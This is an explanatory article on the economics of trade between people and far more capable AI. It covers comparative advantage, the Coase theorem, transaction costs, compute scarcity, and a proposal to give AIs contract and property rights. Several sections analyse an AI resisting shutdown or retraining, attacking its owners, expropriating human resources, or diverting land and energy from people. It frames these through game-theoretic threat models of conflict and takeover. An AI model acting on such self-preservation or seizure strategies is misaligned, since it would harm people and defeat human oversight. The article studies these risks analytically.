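# Trade between humans and far more capable AI: transaction costs and the limits of enforcement

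## Comparative advantage, the Coase theorem and what they assume

Economists, legal scholars and writers on AI safety disagree about how an artificial intelligence (AI) that became better than people at every task would deal with them. It might buy what it wanted from people, take it, or ignore them and do all the work itself. Those who expect it to buy usually start from two results in economics. The theory of comparative advantage shows how someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone worse at everything. According to the Coase theorem, parties who have clear rights and can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient arrangement, whoever held the rights at the start. Critics mostly accept the logic of both results but doubt whether the conditions would hold between people and such an AI.

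### Why the better producer still trades

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 designs or 100 repairs, and a person can make one design or one repair.

| | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Designs in an hour | 1,000 | 1 |
| Repairs in an hour | 100 | 1 |
| Cost of one repair, in designs | 10 | 1 |

The AI has an absolute advantage in both jobs because it does each one faster. The bottom row shows how many designs each gives up to do one repair. The AI could have made 10 designs in the 36 seconds it spends on a repair, while a person could have made one in the hour they spend. Economists call the value of the best alternative someone gives up an opportunity cost, and whoever has the lower opportunity cost for a job has the comparative advantage in it. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in repairs, despite being a hundred times slower at them.

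Any price between 1 and 10 designs per repair therefore leaves both sides better off. At a price of 4, the AI spends 14.4 seconds making four designs and avoids a repair that would have taken it 36 seconds. It saves 21.6 seconds, enough to make six more designs. The person spends an hour on the repair and gets four designs, instead of the one they could have made in that time.

The political economist David Ricardo published the classic example of comparative advantage in 1817, in a chapter called *On Foreign Trade*. In his example, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make its cloth and 120 to make its wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. If each country makes both goods, the total is 390 man-years. If England makes the cloth for both countries, Portugal makes the wine for both and they swap, the total falls to 360. England saves 20 man-years and Portugal saves 10, even though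 Portugal is better at making both goods.

Trade can still benefit both sides if an AI becomes more productive at every task in the same proportion. In Hendrickson's (2026) *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, a grower who becomes ten times as productive at both carrots and bananas still gives up four carrots for each banana. Similarly, an AI that could make 10,000 designs or 1,000 repairs an hour would still give up 10 designs for each repair, though buying a repair for 4 designs would now save it only 2.16 seconds. The gain disappears if the AI improves only at repairs and can make 1,000 of either an hour. It would then give up one design for each repair, as the person does, and no price would benefit both.

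All of this depends on the AI's time being scarce. An AI with hours to spare could do its own repairs without producing fewer designs. According to a 2026 Econlib article, the scarce resource is computing power for AI and time for people. The economics writer Noah Smith bases his case for continued human work on the scarcity of computing power.

### The Coase theorem

In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960, reprinted in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, 1988), the economist Ronald Coase describes a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a neighbouring farmer's land. A third steer would destroy crops worth $3. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping that steer costs $3 in compensation. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of the steer, and keeping it means forgoing that money. The law determines who pays whom, but the herd ends up the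 same size because the third steer costs its owner $3 either way.

The argument requires two conditions. The neighbours' rights must be settled first, because until then neither knows who has to pay for what, and bargaining must be free of cost. Economists disagree about what the theorem is. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of versions, many of which contradict one another. In Medema's own version, rational parties who can bargain without cost will use resources efficiently, so that no further deal could help one of them without hurting another. The stronger claim, that they will settle on the *same* use of resources wherever the rights began, holds only under extra conditions. One is that a lack of wealth does not limit what people can offer for the things they value. A more recent attempt at a formal proof, *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025), assumes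 well-defined property rights, no transaction costs and rational agents, which it takes to be the prevailing reading.

An arrangement can be efficient in this sense even if one side owns nearly everything. Coase thought how the law assigns new rights would normally have a negligible effect on what an economy produces, but he made an exception for upheavals on the scale of the abolition of slavery. Whether people own their labour when they face a far stronger AI is a question on that scale.

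Critics of Coase such as Paul Samuelson also doubted that free bargaining would always end in a deal, because two self-interested parties may fight over how to divide the gain. Coase conceded that this could happen but thought it rare. He argued that people who cannot reach agreement neither buy nor sell, so they usually have no income, and the trait has little survival value. This is a fair reply for people who need an income, but it is weaker for an AI that loses only 21.6 seconds by walking away from a repair.

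Coase's Chicago colleague George Stigler named the theorem in a 1966 textbook, although it describes the frictionless bargaining of economic theory, a world Coase was "hoping to persuade economists to leave." Medema estimates that about two-thirds of Coase's original article is about the institutions that people build because coordination is costly. Coase illustrated the effect of bargaining costs with another pair of neighbours, ranchers and farmers who cannot afford to negotiate. Suppose the ranchers could prevent all crop damage for $80 and the farmers could prevent it for $50. If the law makes the ranchers liable, they spend the $80. If it does not, the farmers spend $50 and the economy is $30 richer. When bargaining is costly, the starting rights affect how much there is to share as well as who gets it.

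### Transaction costs

Transaction costs are the costs of making a bargain and carrying it out. Coase listed several, including those of discovering whom to deal with, negotiating, drawing up the contract and inspecting the result. He also quoted the economist Carl Dahlman's shorter classification into search and information costs, bargaining and decision costs, and policing and enforcement costs. For work that people might do for an AI, it helps to divide them slightly further, into search, bargaining, instruction, verification and enforcement.

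Search is the AI's effort to find a person who can do the repair, and the person's effort to find an AI that wants to buy it. Bargaining sets the price at four designs and settles who bears the loss if the machine breaks again next week. Instruction is telling the person which machine to repair, what is wrong with it and what standard the work must meet. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the example of a lawyer who only has to tell a mechanic that the car is making an odd noise. Such a short instruction is enough because the mechanic knows more about cars than the lawyer does. An AI that hired people for repairs would be in the opposite position, because it would know more about the work than the person doing it.

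Verification means finding out whether the other side delivered what it agreed to. The AI must check whether the repair will hold, and the person must check whether the four designs are any good, which may be harder. Enforcement covers anything that penalizes cheating, from a court to a bad reputation. The AI's share of all these transaction costs for each repair is its overhead, which is subtracted from the 21.6 seconds.

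Economists define transaction costs in two ways. Allen (1999), in *Transaction Costs*, separates a "neoclassical" definition, the costs of trading across a market, from a "property rights" definition, the costs of establishing and enforcing property rights. The five types above fit mainly the first definition, because they describe two parties who already intend to trade. They leave out the price of the lock on the workshop door, which the second definition includes. Barzel and Allen (2023), in *Transaction Costs*, conclude that where costs of this second kind are positive, property rights are never perfect and the Coase theorem does not hold. How far the theorem fails depends on how large the costs are. Neighbours under a working legal system can protect their property with a cheap lock, but nobody knows what it would cost to secure property against an AI that is better than people at everything,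 including getting past locks.

### What both results take for granted

Ricardo's example of two countries and Coase's example of two neighbours rest on the same assumptions, which neither author had much reason to spell out. Each party owns itself and its goods, can refuse a deal, will continue to exist without one, and can count on the other to keep a promise.

The essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates the role of ownership with a variant of Ricardo's model in which England's dictator conquers Portugal. The arithmetic of cloth and wine is unchanged, so the dictator still has a reason to assign each population the work in which it has a comparative advantage. But whether the Portuguese gain anything depends on what the dictator wants. Horses were always in the same position as the conquered Portuguese, because they never agreed terms with their owners and could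 not opt out.

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. In the designs-and-repairs example, the person can make one design or one repair an hour alone and in peace, so they will not sell a repair for less than one design. If the alternative to a deal is robbery, they will accept less, and if it is death, they may do the repair for nothing, even though the table of outputs is the same in each case. A peaceful outside option can also be worth very little. Most people today could not feed themselves from land of their own, so a person whom the AI neither harms nor trades with does well only if other people are still there to trade with.

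The exchange depends on a promise because its two halves take different amounts of time. The AI needs 14.4 seconds for its designs and the person needs an hour for the repair, so one side has to go first and trust the other. Courts can usually enforce such promises between people, but they may not be able to when one side is stronger than the court. Economists already know this problem from politics, where it is an obstacle to a "political Coase theorem" because nobody can hold rulers to a bargain.

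Ricardo did state one further condition, which is that capital stays at home. If English capital and labour could move freely, he wrote, the owners of that capital and the consumers of both countries would be better off with both the cloth and the wine made in Portugal. He thought people's attachment to their own country, and their fear of losing sight of their money, would prevent this. No such attachment keeps chips and power stations in place. A reply to *AI alignment through comparative advantage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point with two castaways on an island that has food for exactly two. Ordinary castaways gain by cooperating. But if one of them can copy itself and becomes the more productive, it has a motive to kill the other and use the food to support a copy. Ricardo's example excludes this possibility, because Portugal cannot use England's food to create more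 Portuguese workers.

### Three questions that people run together

The theory of comparative advantage implies that gains from trade nearly always exist. They require only that two producers have different opportunity costs, and a person and an AI are so unlike that they are unlikely to face the same tradeoff between every pair of tasks. However, the transaction costs may still exceed the gains.

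Gains from trade don't guarantee that people can live on their share. In Hendrickson's rule, people do a task as long as *w*/*L* < *c*/*A*, where *w* is the wage, *L* is what a worker produces, *c* is the price of a unit of computing and *A* is what the AI produces with that unit. Suppose the unit is an hour of the AI's time, priced at the 1,000 designs it could make. The AI could instead make 100 repairs in that hour, so *c*/*A* is 1,000/100, or 10 designs per repair. A person who makes one repair an hour therefore keeps the work at any wage below 10 designs an hour. But the person also needs food, energy and shelter to stay alive. If this upkeep costs the equivalent of 6 designs for every hour worked, a wage between 6 and 10 covers it. If it costs 12, every trade still leaves the person better off than no trade, but no wage the AI would pay is enough to live on.

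Hendrickson, who thinks fears of mass unemployment rest on bad price theory, accepts that the question of what people would earn needs an answer, because in his account a falling relative wage keeps them competitive as AI improves. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* treats that question as the whole issue. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across the full range of tasks.) The essay argues that the theory of comparative advantage identifies who should do which task but leaves open what anyone earns. It adds that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, while many gains from trade remain unexploited. Hunger has many causes besides low wages, so the figure says little about AI in particular, but it does show that having a place in the division of labour doesn't guarantee enough to eat.

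Wages can also fall sharply without anyone losing a job. In the model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI that matches the average person in competence and coordination lowers specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' wages from 2.41 to 1.30, in the model's units, with no drop in employment. When the AI is better than human specialists, people remain worth hiring if their pay reflects their productivity relative to the AI and the cost of computing. This condition comes from comparative advantage, but the pay must also cover their outside option, which comparative advantage doesn't guarantee.

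Even when an AI gains from trading with people, it may gain more by taking their resources. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short essay, compares the two gains in units of energy. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the AI trades two hamburgers for one video, it spends 10 joules instead of 20 and so saves 10. If it takes the 10,000 joules that the person was about to use, it can make 500 videos. The essay concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have some guarantee against robbery, but does not make people without one any safer. The comparison leaves out the damage, risk or retaliation that robbery could bring on the AI, and much of the disagreement is over how large these would be.

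### How much more capable

"Far more capable" can refer to productivity or to power. In terms of productivity, it means much better than people at every task, including the parts of a job that people now keep. Econlib cites research from 2024 in which algorithms beat radiologists at reading chest X-rays, while the radiologists still talked to patients and judged whether an abnormality called for treatment. An AI that is far more capable in this sense would be better at those tasks too. Its margin would still vary from task to task, as it does between designs and repairs, and comparative advantage depends on that variation.

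Power is the ability to take things and escape the consequences. It does not necessarily grow with productivity. An AI could design a thousand times faster than any engineer and still depend on an electricity supplier that can cut it off. Thompson considers several levels of power for an AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc that they own. At the lowest level, a government can still punish theft. The AI then buys its zinc, provided that the government would lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it, because otherwise the threat is not credible. At a higher level, no government can punish the AI, but people can flee to a rival AI's territory. Thompson argues that a patient AI would then take less than it could, because people stripped of everything would move some of their zinc production to the rival. At a still higher level, people have nowhere to flee. A patient AI would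 still hold back, because people who expect to lose everything have less incentive to make zinc, which would leave less to take later. In both of these cases, the AI would take part of people's output rather than buy it, and leave them enough that they still have reason to stay or keep producing.

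## The case that scarce AI capacity leaves work for people

Some economists expect people to keep well-paid work even if AI becomes better than they are at everything, because the supply of AI will always be limited. Smith (2024) makes a much-debated version of this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may one day beat people at every conceivable task, but still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have good jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024.

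### Too valuable to spare

Smith begins with Marc, a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. Marc still pays the secretary to type, because he can't make deals while he is typing. This works only because Marc can't copy himself and have the copy do the typing. Smith calls a limit that holds back one producer but not the other a producer-specific constraint. For AI, the constraint is computing power, or compute. AI needs compute to run, and the world has a finite amount at any moment, while human brains and muscles need none.

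In the main example of the essay, which Smith reposted in 2026, one gigaflop of compute (a stylised unit) can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for a one-hour appointment. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The same gigaflop could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it for the appointment means a net loss of $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce less than $1,200, because the human's other work is worth less than $200 an hour.

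None of this requires people to keep a skill that AI lacks, though writers on both sides often assume it does. *Why I'm worried about job loss* (2026) treats the deep knowledge of senior staff as their comparative advantage, and predicts that it will protect only increasingly senior staff.

Smith's argument requires enough valuable work to use all the AI's compute. With more compute, the $2,000 engineering jobs may run out, and the best remaining use of the next gigaflop may be the $1,000 appointment. The human doctor then has to compete with an AI doctor.

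### Whether more AI ends the argument

A reader objected that AI would become exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels did. Smith replied that no amount of abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, which drives up the price of AI's most productive uses. This raises the opportunity cost of diverting AI to its least productive uses, and Smith expects that cost to keep rising "without limit". If income reached $10 million per person, he says, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

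Economists were still arguing over this point in 2026. David Deming, a Harvard economist, argued on the podcast *The Context Window* that because of comparative advantage, even superintelligence would not end human work. He named Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, as a friendly adversary on whether the principle survives "free, infinitely replicable AI". If AI were literally free, it would have no opportunity cost, because using it for one job would mean giving up nothing elsewhere. But AI that anyone can copy still has an opportunity cost as long as each copy needs chips to run on.

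Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out what happens between those extremes. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work for some finite amount of compute, and that the stock of compute is finite at each moment but grows without bound. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests food and energy production as examples. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is supplementary: the economy can grow while the amount of it stays fixed. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If all work is of that kind, output becomes a simple sum:

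*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Y* is output, *Q* is the stock of compute, *H* is the compute needed to replicate everyone's labour, and *A* is the output from one more unit of compute. Each worker earns *A* times the compute needed to replace them. If five human appointments do the work of one AI appointment, Smith's doctor replaces a fifth of a gigaflop and earns a fifth of the price of a gigaflop. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, since otherwise AI would take over that work too.

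On this model, Smith is right that the opportunity cost of AI never reaches zero, but it does not keep rising. When a shortage of compute holds automation back, *A* falls as compute accumulates and then levels off at a positive value. Restrepo also has a version in which AI does scientific research. In that version, the formula implies an endless rise because each discovery makes all compute more productive, and with it every hour of human work. Smith's stronger claim therefore seems to depend less on how much a rich society spends than on whether AI keeps finding better ways to produce things.

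Even then, workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero, because compute grows much faster than the population. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, and 10⁵⁴ for all the computers the economy might eventually have. At the top estimate for a brain, ten billion people would contribute 10²⁸, or one part in 10²⁶ of the computers' total.

Wages can become a vanishing share of a much larger economy and still be higher than they are now. Restrepo proves that total wages would be higher than before AI by imagining a zone without AI. A small group of workers who moved there could produce as much as people did before AI existed. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already produce at least that much outside the zone, and their wages must reflect it. The result applies to workers as a group, and people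 with some skills may be worse off.

How abruptly people lose out depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually as it becomes affordable, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and only missing algorithms hold AI back, the last people who can do a valuable task earn a premium, which disappears as soon as an algorithm can do it. Smith accepts that something like this could happen. In a model he recommends, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages suddenly collapse, though not to zero, when machines take over the final task.

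### A limit that people do not share

Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if land and energy are scarce and AI can use them too. People in the zone without AI need these resources and would have to bid against the AI economy for them. He expects AI to help expand the supply of both, which would limit the damage.

Smith's example of the doctor shows why it matters whether people and AI need the same scarce resource. If the number of chips is fixed and all of them are busy with $2,000 engineering jobs, the AI's owner could not use the food, fuel and land that support the doctor to run more AI, so the doctor's $200 is a pure gain. But suppose the owner can turn energy and land into more chips. If the resources that support the doctor for an hour could instead support more than a tenth of a gigaflop, they would yield more than $200 of engineering. The owner could then outbid the doctor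 for them even if the doctor spent every dollar earned, and the doctor could not afford to live despite still having a comparative advantage in medicine.

The resource that limits how much the AI can do may be chips, which people do not consume, or it may be energy or land, which people cannot do without. The stock of chips can grow without endangering people only if that growth does not use up the energy and land they need.

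Smith makes the same distinction. He writes that if energy were all it took to make more compute, letting people starve to run more AI might be profitable. He points out that agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves nearby households short. But he doubts that energy is the real bottleneck, citing Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a semiconductor factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over that time, so something specific to chipmaking must be driving the increase.

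Rock's Law shows that chips are hard to make, but not that their supply will stop growing. Steve Newman, who writes a blog about AI, made this point to Smith in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, and Smith agreed. Newman argued that the world economy could keep building factories even if each cost more than the last, and could build more of the current generation if the next became unaffordable.

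Newman's main objection was about the long run. He accepted that compute is always limited in the short term, because nobody can convert a farm into chips overnight. But he asked Smith to imagine a "planetary overlord" who cares only about material wealth. Over time, the overlord could reprogram a farm robot to clear land for a chip factory, cover fields with solar panels and divert household electricity to construction. Newman asked why such an overlord would scale back the factories to keep people alive. Smith replied that it depends on technology and that he did not know the answer. He compared the overlord's world to a classroom example where one person owns everything and everyone else starves, which economists still count as efficient.

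Smith and Newman ended up agreeing on most of the logic. If something naturally limits the resources that can go into making and running AI, there should be plenty of work for people. A government could get the same result by limiting the energy that goes to data centres. It could also nationalise natural resources and distribute the proceeds, in which case people might not need jobs. If none of this happens, a large part of the population could end up in poverty, though Smith added that this also requires AI to replace human skills across the board. They disagreed about whether a serious natural limit would arise, and Newman did not expect one.

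Newman had also objected that people would do lower-quality work than AI and that dealing with them would add overhead. Smith's essay answers the point about quality by arguing that AI would be too valuable elsewhere to spare for lesser jobs, however well it did them. This works as long as AI stays expensive. Suppose an hour-long appointment with an AI is worth $1,000 to a patient, and one with a human doctor is worth less than $300. If an hour of AI costs $2,000, no patient will pay for it, and the human doctor's job is safe. If it costs $700, the patient gains $300 by seeing the AI, which is more than they would gain from seeing the human for free. Lower pay cannot save the doctor's job in that case unless several ordinary appointments can replace one excellent one, and quantity can rarely replace quality in diagnosis, though it may in work like digging ditches.

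Scarce AI capacity also makes the overhead problem worse, because overhead costs more when the AI's time is more valuable. At $2,000 an hour, six minutes of that time would cost $200, as much as the doctor's appointment is worth.

In the 2026 repost, Smith complains that most people took the essay to promise plentiful, high-paying jobs no matter how good AI gets. He says he argued that such jobs are possible, and that one reason they might survive is a constraint on the total amount of AI that doesn't apply to people. Given such a constraint, he thinks comparative advantage will ensure that people still have good jobs. His two examples are limits on compute and restrictions on the energy, land and other resources that data centres can use, both of which he says amount to restricting data centres. He now presents the essay as an argument for some limit on data centres, though perhaps not the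 hard cap that Bernie Sanders advocates. In his view, the economic danger is that AI will take the land and energy people need, rather than their jobs.

This is a considerable change of emphasis from the 2024 text, which left open whether governments would need to intervene at all, because the difficulty of making chips might be enough to protect people. The new introduction is still a little too optimistic, since limiting data centres does not by itself make the remaining jobs good. Under a loose limit, compute could become very cheap, and as Econlib notes, the floor under human wages would fall with it. A tighter limit would keep compute and human work more valuable, but society would get less from AI.

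### Differences between people and AI

Maxwell Tabarrok's argument in *What About The Horses?* (2025) relies more on the differences between people and AI than on the amount of AI. He was responding to a model by Matthew Barnett that counts each AI agent as an extra human worker. In that model, a large influx of workers lowers wages, at least until investment in buildings and machines catches up.

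Tabarrok objects that AI would not be a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute replaces the same number of people in every task, so an AI that could replace 10 software engineers would also have to replace exactly 10 mechanics or 10 piano teachers. An AI that could replace 1,000 engineers but only two economists would be an imperfect substitute, even though it was better than people at both jobs. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of worker can replace another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and just under 2 between highly skilled and less skilled people. Tabarrok argues that if people with and without degrees are such imperfect substitutes for each other, AI is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for either.

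He concludes from this that more AI always raises how much a person can produce, because each extra person frees AIs to focus on what they do best. He adds that wages need not rise, since the price of what people make could fall faster than their output grows. He expects any rise in wages to come from better technology, more investment, and spending by AI's owners on things that people make.

A commenter on Tabarrok's essay could not see why perfect substitution matters, since a buyer choosing between two products takes whichever is cheaper for the purpose, whether or not its lead is the same for every purpose. The designs-and-repairs example suggests that Tabarrok and the commenter are each right under different conditions. In that example, the AI has a bigger lead over people in designs than in repairs, so it is an imperfect substitute for them. Suppose the AI's time is so scarce that it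 makes only designs, and people have to mend all the machines built from them. More AI capacity then means more broken machines, and the people who mend them can charge more. But once the AI has enough time to do repairs as well, a person who does one saves it 36 seconds, which is enough time to make 10 designs, and doubling the AI's capacity doesn't change that number.

Restrepo gets the same result for a whole economy. In the model, the compute needed to replace a person varies from task to task, as Tabarrok says it should, but *Q* and *H* are eventually added together. At that point, more compute no longer makes an hour of human work more productive unless it also improves technology. Tabarrok's "always" is therefore too strong. Differences between people and AI determine which jobs people do and can raise wages during the transition, but they cannot substitute for scarce AI capacity.

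The AI can do both jobs without contradicting Ricardo. Restrepo explains that only one of the two countries in Ricardo's example has to specialise. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods and its own costs set the price, which benefits the smaller party. An AI would give up 10 designs to do a repair itself, so when several AI owners compete for repairs, a person can charge close to 10 designs for each one, whereas a single AI with no competitors could offer barely more than 1.

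Tabarrok describes the argument as plausible and supported by history, but not a mathematical deduction. He worries most about a future in which AI's intelligence stagnates while robotics advances quickly. The worst case, he writes, would be fairly expensive robots about as intelligent as people, which could replace many workers without bringing much new technology or wealth. He also imagines people spending their incomes on status goods in virtual worlds, where AI makes everything they want, but he considers both scenarios unlikely.

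### A fixed number of AIs

In 2025 Seb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, published a web tool that illustrates comparative advantage. It divides work between 10 people and 10 AIs. Even when the AIs are far better at everything, total output is highest if people do some of the jobs, such as making artisan furniture or providing therapy.

Simon Lermen criticised Krier's tool in *Comparative advantage and AI*, in part because it fixes the number of AIs at 10 when their owners could run as many as they liked. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay roughly estimated that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, and a new AI worker about 20 minutes. That comparison leaves out the cost of the chips the new AI runs on, and Smith's argument depends on those chips being scarce. If chips are available, though, the tool needs to include more AIs, and eventually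 the question is whether people are using resources that another AI could use better.

Lermen also took Krier to be offering comparative advantage as a reason to expect that people would be fine. Krier objected. He had already acknowledged under his original post that comparative advantage is not enough to ensure human flourishing, and he told Lermen that he did not believe it would by itself make AI development go well. *On comparative advantage and AGI* sides with Krier, arguing that comparative advantage does only what it is meant to do and that Lermen was attacking a position nobody held. Lermen later conceded that part of his post seemed unfair to Krier, but said that other people do make the argument.

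Lermen also argues that handmade furniture and therapy are worth something to people but nothing to an AI, and people can't trade with an AI that wants nothing they can make. Smith and Tabarrok avoid this problem by assuming that people own the AI. The patient in Smith's clinic is a person, and Tabarrok expects spending by the AI's human owners to support wages. Smith does worry that AI might successfully demand ownership of its own means of production. An AI that owned itself would still have scarce time, but people could sell it only what it wanted for its own purposes, such as repairs to its machines or materials from their land.

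## The case that peaceful trade would pay AI more than conquest

An AI that owned itself could get repairs or materials from people by paying for them or by taking them. Those who expect it to pay argue that fighting uses up resources, and that a conqueror gives up everything it might have bought later. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein turned this argument into a formal model in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They think present law would push people and advanced AIs into a war that neither side wants, and that letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue could prevent it.

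### A war that neither side wants

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that pursue goals people do not share, can anticipate what others will do, and could either win or lose a fight with humanity. They call these AIs moderately powerful and describe their abilities as roughly human, allowing for abilities well above or below that level.

Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, so it will switch off or retrain the first one. Either action would stop the AI from achieving its goals, which gives it a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side, so the AI also has a reason to strike at anyone who might help its owner.

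Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players. Each can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own projects. Deleting or retraining an AI counts as an attack by humans.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In an illustrative example, each side ends up with 3,000 if they ignore each other but only 1,000 if they fight, because the war destroys the rest. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

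Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to delete it. Salib and Goldstein also consider a law that protects AIs from deletion but lets their owners keep them at work. Suppose an AI that obeys under this law gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But this peace is fragile because it depends on a one-sided attack being worth 5,000, which is enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, no division could give both sides enough. The AI also has reason to doubt that the protection will last, since people lose something whenever its treatment improves.

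### Why small contracts would work better than a treaty

Salib and Goldstein reject the obvious remedy, a contract in which each side promises not to attack, because nobody could enforce it. If the AI broke the contract and won the war, no courts would be left to hear the case, and perhaps no people to bring it. People could also break the contract without being punished if they were sure of winning.

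Without a court, a buyer who already has the goods does better by not paying, and a seller who already has the money does better by not delivering. In Salib and Goldstein's numbers, an honest exchange gives each side 3, while cheating gives the cheat 5 and the victim 0. Because each side fears being cheated, they don't trade, and each is left with 1. Courts can survive a dispute over an ordinary sale, so the victim can sue and the court can make the cheat pay compensation. After legal costs, each side ends up with 2. Since a cheat now gets 2 instead of the 3 from an honest exchange, the two sides trade and seldom need the court.

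In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked whether reputation could enforce bargains without courts. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that elsewhere it builds on law. He asked Filan to imagine Apple with no legal protection against anyone who had the passwords to its bank accounts. As an example of an enforceable bargain, he described people selling an AI some computing time, to use as it likes, in return for the AI curing a type of cancer. If the people then withheld the computing time, a judge could order them to provide it.

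Two sides can trade repeatedly but can fight an all-out war only once. In the full model, a round of honest trade gives both sides 3, and an attack ends the game with the payoffs in the table. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, more than the 5,000 it would get by attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then keep trading out of self-interest. They also cite evidence that trading partners fight less, both in Indian cities and among nations.

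A court can punish someone who cheats on a sale, but it cannot stop an AI that is able to overthrow it. According to this argument, the AI would leave the court in place because it expects to gain more from future sales than from conquest.

### Which rights AIs would need

A right to make contracts is of little use to an AI that cannot own property, because its owner or the government could take whatever it earned. The AI also needs a right to sue people who damage it, or they could threaten it with damage to get better terms. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy Jewish merchants and seized their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese, because they could not recover a debt once the Inquisition had imprisoned the debtor.

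They therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue under tort law for compensation when they are wrongfully harmed. Corporations already have these rights, although they aren't human and often pursue goals that others do not share.

Salib and Goldstein would withhold some other rights. AIs with a right to reproduce could soon outnumber people, and AIs with a right to improve themselves could quickly become much stronger. A right to privacy would make it harder for people to notice either. They would also impose duties on AIs, such as reporting how they use their computing power and avoiding work on weapons. An AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose, but one with property could lose some of it for breaking these rules.

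### Where the law stood in 2026

In 2026 AIs had none of these rights. According to Salib and Goldstein, anyone who made a deal with an AI could break it without legal penalty, and the AI's owner could forbid the deal or keep the proceeds. Salib told Filan that it is probably illegal for a bank to open an account in an AI's name. He added that if a company emptied its model's cryptocurrency wallet, the law would treat the coins as the company's own.

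The American states of Idaho and Utah passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person in 2022 and 2024, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property. Such laws would obstruct Salib and Goldstein's proposal even if legislators meant only to block broader claims to personhood.

AI developers have made their models a few promises that no court would enforce. In an experiment published in early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave a Claude model the chance to object to its training and offered it money to spend on its own aims if it did. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models about their preferences before retiring them, but did not commit to acting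 on the answers.

The experiment resembles one of Salib and Goldstein's small contracts, because each side had something the other might want. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights is closer to a protection from deletion. The models give nothing in return, and the company can withdraw the promise.

### How patient the AI would have to be

The figure of 1,667 rounds assumes that the AI cares as much about the last round as about the first. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that if it cared less about later gains, trade would in general just need more rounds to overtake attack. This is true only of a very patient AI, as a calculation they do not make shows. Suppose the AI values a gain in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same gain now. Then even endless trade is worth only

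3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)

Endless trade is worth more than the 5,000 from attack only if *d* is greater than 0.9994. If *d* is 0.9995, endless trade is worth 6,000, and its total passes 5,000 after 3,583 rounds. If *d* is 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so its total never reaches 5,000.

How patient the AI must be depends on the length of a round, which the article does not specify. In the interview, Salib describes people and AIs waking up each day and deciding whether to fight or trade. With daily rounds, trade would overtake attack after 1,667 rounds, or about four and a half years, and the AI must value a gain a year away at more than about 80% of the same gain today. Many human investors are more patient than that. With yearly rounds, trade would take almost 1,700 years to overtake attack, and the AI would have to discount the future by less than 0.06% a year.

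An AI that cares equally about all times may still doubt that trade will last. The same formula applies if *d* is the chance that trade survives from one round to the next. The AI must then expect trade to continue for more than 1,667 rounds on average, or over four and a half years if rounds are daily. This is probably a bigger obstacle than impatience. Salib and Goldstein themselves warn that some human comparative advantages could expire within years instead of decades. They also accept that the game must have no fixed end. If the AI knew which round was the last, it would have no reason to hold back in that round. People would foresee this and attack a round earlier, and cooperation could unravel from there.

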